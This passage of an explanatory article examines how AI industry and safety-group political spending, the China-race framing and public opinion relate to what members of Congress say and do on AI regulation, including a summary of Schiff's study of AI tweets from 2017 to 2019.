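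After the election, some winners took positions that fit the aims of the networks that had supported them. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Foushee promised to demand federal transparency and technical standards. Maloy has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Nobody has shown that the money caused these positions.

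Other recipients disappointed their funders. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was one of Leading the Future's largest beneficiaries but called for federal guardrails and said AI could cure cancer or "destroy our kids". Donalds supported state AI regulation, which the network's funders oppose.

Critics say the spending was aimed at other politicians watching the race. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Daily Caller News Foundation, in *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, that Leading the Future sought to "intimidate" lawmakers into not "sticking their necks out on AI safety". Attacking Bores was a plausible way to intimidate them, but in September, less than three months after he lost, members of both parties were publicly demanding AI rules. Bores said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

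Fear of AI money could still have kept some members quiet. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members to fear voters more, and the exit polls support him. But a member in a safe seat may worry more about a well-funded primary challenger than about general-election voters.

Access to members may matter most when they say nothing about AI in public. A network that wants fewer rules needs only enough allies to block a bill or weaken it in committee. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Counting speeches would miss a senator who never discusses AI in public but quietly refuses to provide the sixtieth vote.

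### Who uses the race with China, and for what

Framing AI as a race with China is useful to companies that want fewer state laws and faster construction. But a member of Congress can agree that America must lead in AI and still doubt that a California safety law would slow a company enough to put China ahead.

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that the AI competition is real. But he told Roll Call that the arms race narrative is "used to unlock" policies that Congress should judge on their own merits, including preemption and faster infrastructure building (*Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*).

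Republicans have linked the AI race to many energy and minerals policies. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs House Energy and Commerce, declared an "AI arms race" during work on a bill that would let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries that process critical minerals. Andy Barr, also of Kentucky, used the race to argue for more coal, and Jake Ellzey of Texas used it to support investment in energy for data centres.

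Democrats have also used the race frame against the administration. Gregory Meeks of New York said at a January 2026 hearing that Trump's chip sales to China were giving away America's advantage, and he promoted his own bill to restrict them. Brian Mast, a Republican, supported a bill to verify the location of exported chips because it would help win the "arms race". Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so this frame can also hurt an AI company.

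Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that wealthy donors who support the industry say they are trying to stop the United States from losing to China, while safety groups describe AI as a threat to jobs, children and the environment. Many Republicans use the same wording as the donors, but Cruz was already warning about losing AI leadership to China in 2016, nine years before Leading the Future existed. The donors may have adopted an argument that they knew would appeal to Republicans.

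Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, said that national security and energy are traditionally Republican issues, and that talk of a race could make data centres more acceptable to Republican voters. If so, Republicans would have a reason to use race language even if no company asked them to. But that language may be losing its appeal. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained in January that members kept repeating it without saying what their strategy was.

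The phrase "national regulatory framework for AI" is hard to interpret. Leading the Future says it supports candidates who want one, and NOTUS calls the phrase an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. Members of Congress who use similar words may mean something different. For example, Erin Houchin and Maria Cantwell both want federal standards, but Cantwell won't accept weak ones in place of state rules.

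### Public letters

Letters are easier to trace than private meetings because they have dates and signatures. For example, the coalition led by Americans for Prosperity asked in 2026 for a temporary ban on state AI laws, repeating a proposal that was already before Congress.

On the safety side, AI employees signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its title closely resembles that of Dario Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so a member who talks about "pacing" AI could have taken the word from either. No member's statement or bill has been tied specifically to the letter. Coxon's resignation had a clearer effect, since members of both parties responded to it by name or within a day.

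OpenAI employees may have had more effect on a donor than on Congress. Brockman backed out of a second planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future amid what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from staff after the Bores race.

### Whether Congress follows the public

Members of Congress could also get their language about AI from the public. Schiff (2024) tested this in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, using data from 2017 to 2019, during Trump's first term: about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence.

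Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames. The innovation frame covers economic growth and productivity, the ethics frame covers matters such as bias, transparency and safety, and the competition frame covers rivalry with countries such as China. A tweet could contain more than one frame.

He then compared how much each group discussed AI from week to week. His models account for each group's own trend, so they test whether an unusually busy week for one group goes with an unusually busy week for another.

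When the public's tweeting rose by one standard deviation, Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI that week, an increase of 22% over its weekly baseline. An equivalent rise in tweeting by Congress came with only a 2% rise among the public. Schiff concludes from this difference that the public leads Congress on AI.

| Frame in public tweets | Rise in Congress's tweets on that frame | Probability of a result this large by chance |
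|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 73.3% |

The public appeared to lead Congress on innovation but not on ethics or competition. A second model, which included the public, Congress and the newspaper together and estimated effects over the following weeks, gave similar results. In that model, public attention explained about 9% to 10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI.

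The result for ethics is less certain than the result for competition. The estimated effect was fairly large, at 13%, but there were too few tweets from Congress to rule out chance. The study therefore doesn't settle whether the public drove attention to ethics.

Ethical concerns still grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half over the three years, while their share of public tweets rose only from about 5% or 6% to 8%. Something other than the public's tweets must explain most of the growth in Congress. Academics, advocacy groups and companies are obvious candidates, but Schiff didn't measure their messages, and members may also have developed the concern on their own.

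The competition frame grew in Congress too, from almost none of members' tweets about AI to about a quarter. This is further evidence that the China-race frame was spreading there years before the AI super PACs appeared.

Schiff warns that these patterns don't prove cause and effect. A major event could have prompted the public and Congress to tweet about AI in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unlikely to be typical voters, and the public's interest in ethics might look different now that most people have used a chatbot. The study doesn't report the parties separately or isolate frontier AI risk, but it gives reason not to assume that members' concerns about AI come mainly from the public.

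### The dispute over motives

Critics of the industry say companies use talk of catastrophe to get rules that favour them. A large company can afford audits and lawyers that a new competitor can't, and a single federal law could free large companies from stricter state laws. Warnings of extreme danger also make their products sound powerful. According to White's tracker, critics have accused Anthropic in particular of pushing policies that would help its business.

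The best reply to the charge that the industry is frightening Congress into regulating AI is that much of the industry has fought such rules. A network funded by OpenAI's president and investors spent more than $8 million against an author of a frontier AI law, which would make little sense if the industry shared that strategy. Critics can answer that companies have different interests and that each supports the rules that suit it. That is probably true, but then critics have to make the charge against a particular company over a particular bill.

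The text of a bill is better evidence than guesses about motives. The AI Kill Switch Act by Ted Lieu and Moran has cost and revenue thresholds, so it would burden the largest companies and spare new ones. The original FRONTIER Act is easier to criticise because it would have limited state rules. A company might support that bill because it fears catastrophe, prefers one regulator to fifty, or both.

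Opponents of regulation also accuse safety groups of promoting a message that donors pay for. The accusation has some merit in the case of Public First Action, which asks Congress to restrain AI companies but gets half of its money from one of them, Anthropic. The public doesn't know who gave some of the rest.

Senators Lindsey Graham, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for licensing AI in 2023, about two years before Public First existed. Polls also found broad support for regulation in both parties. Donors didn't invent the case for regulation, but they can help it reach more people and choose which candidates make it. Leading the Future's message depends on donors just as much, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given $116 million to politics in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans.

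Public First could answer the charge most convincingly by supporting a rule that Anthropic opposes. As long as the two support the same rules, an outsider can't tell whether the group is following its donor or whether the donor chose a group that already agreed with it.
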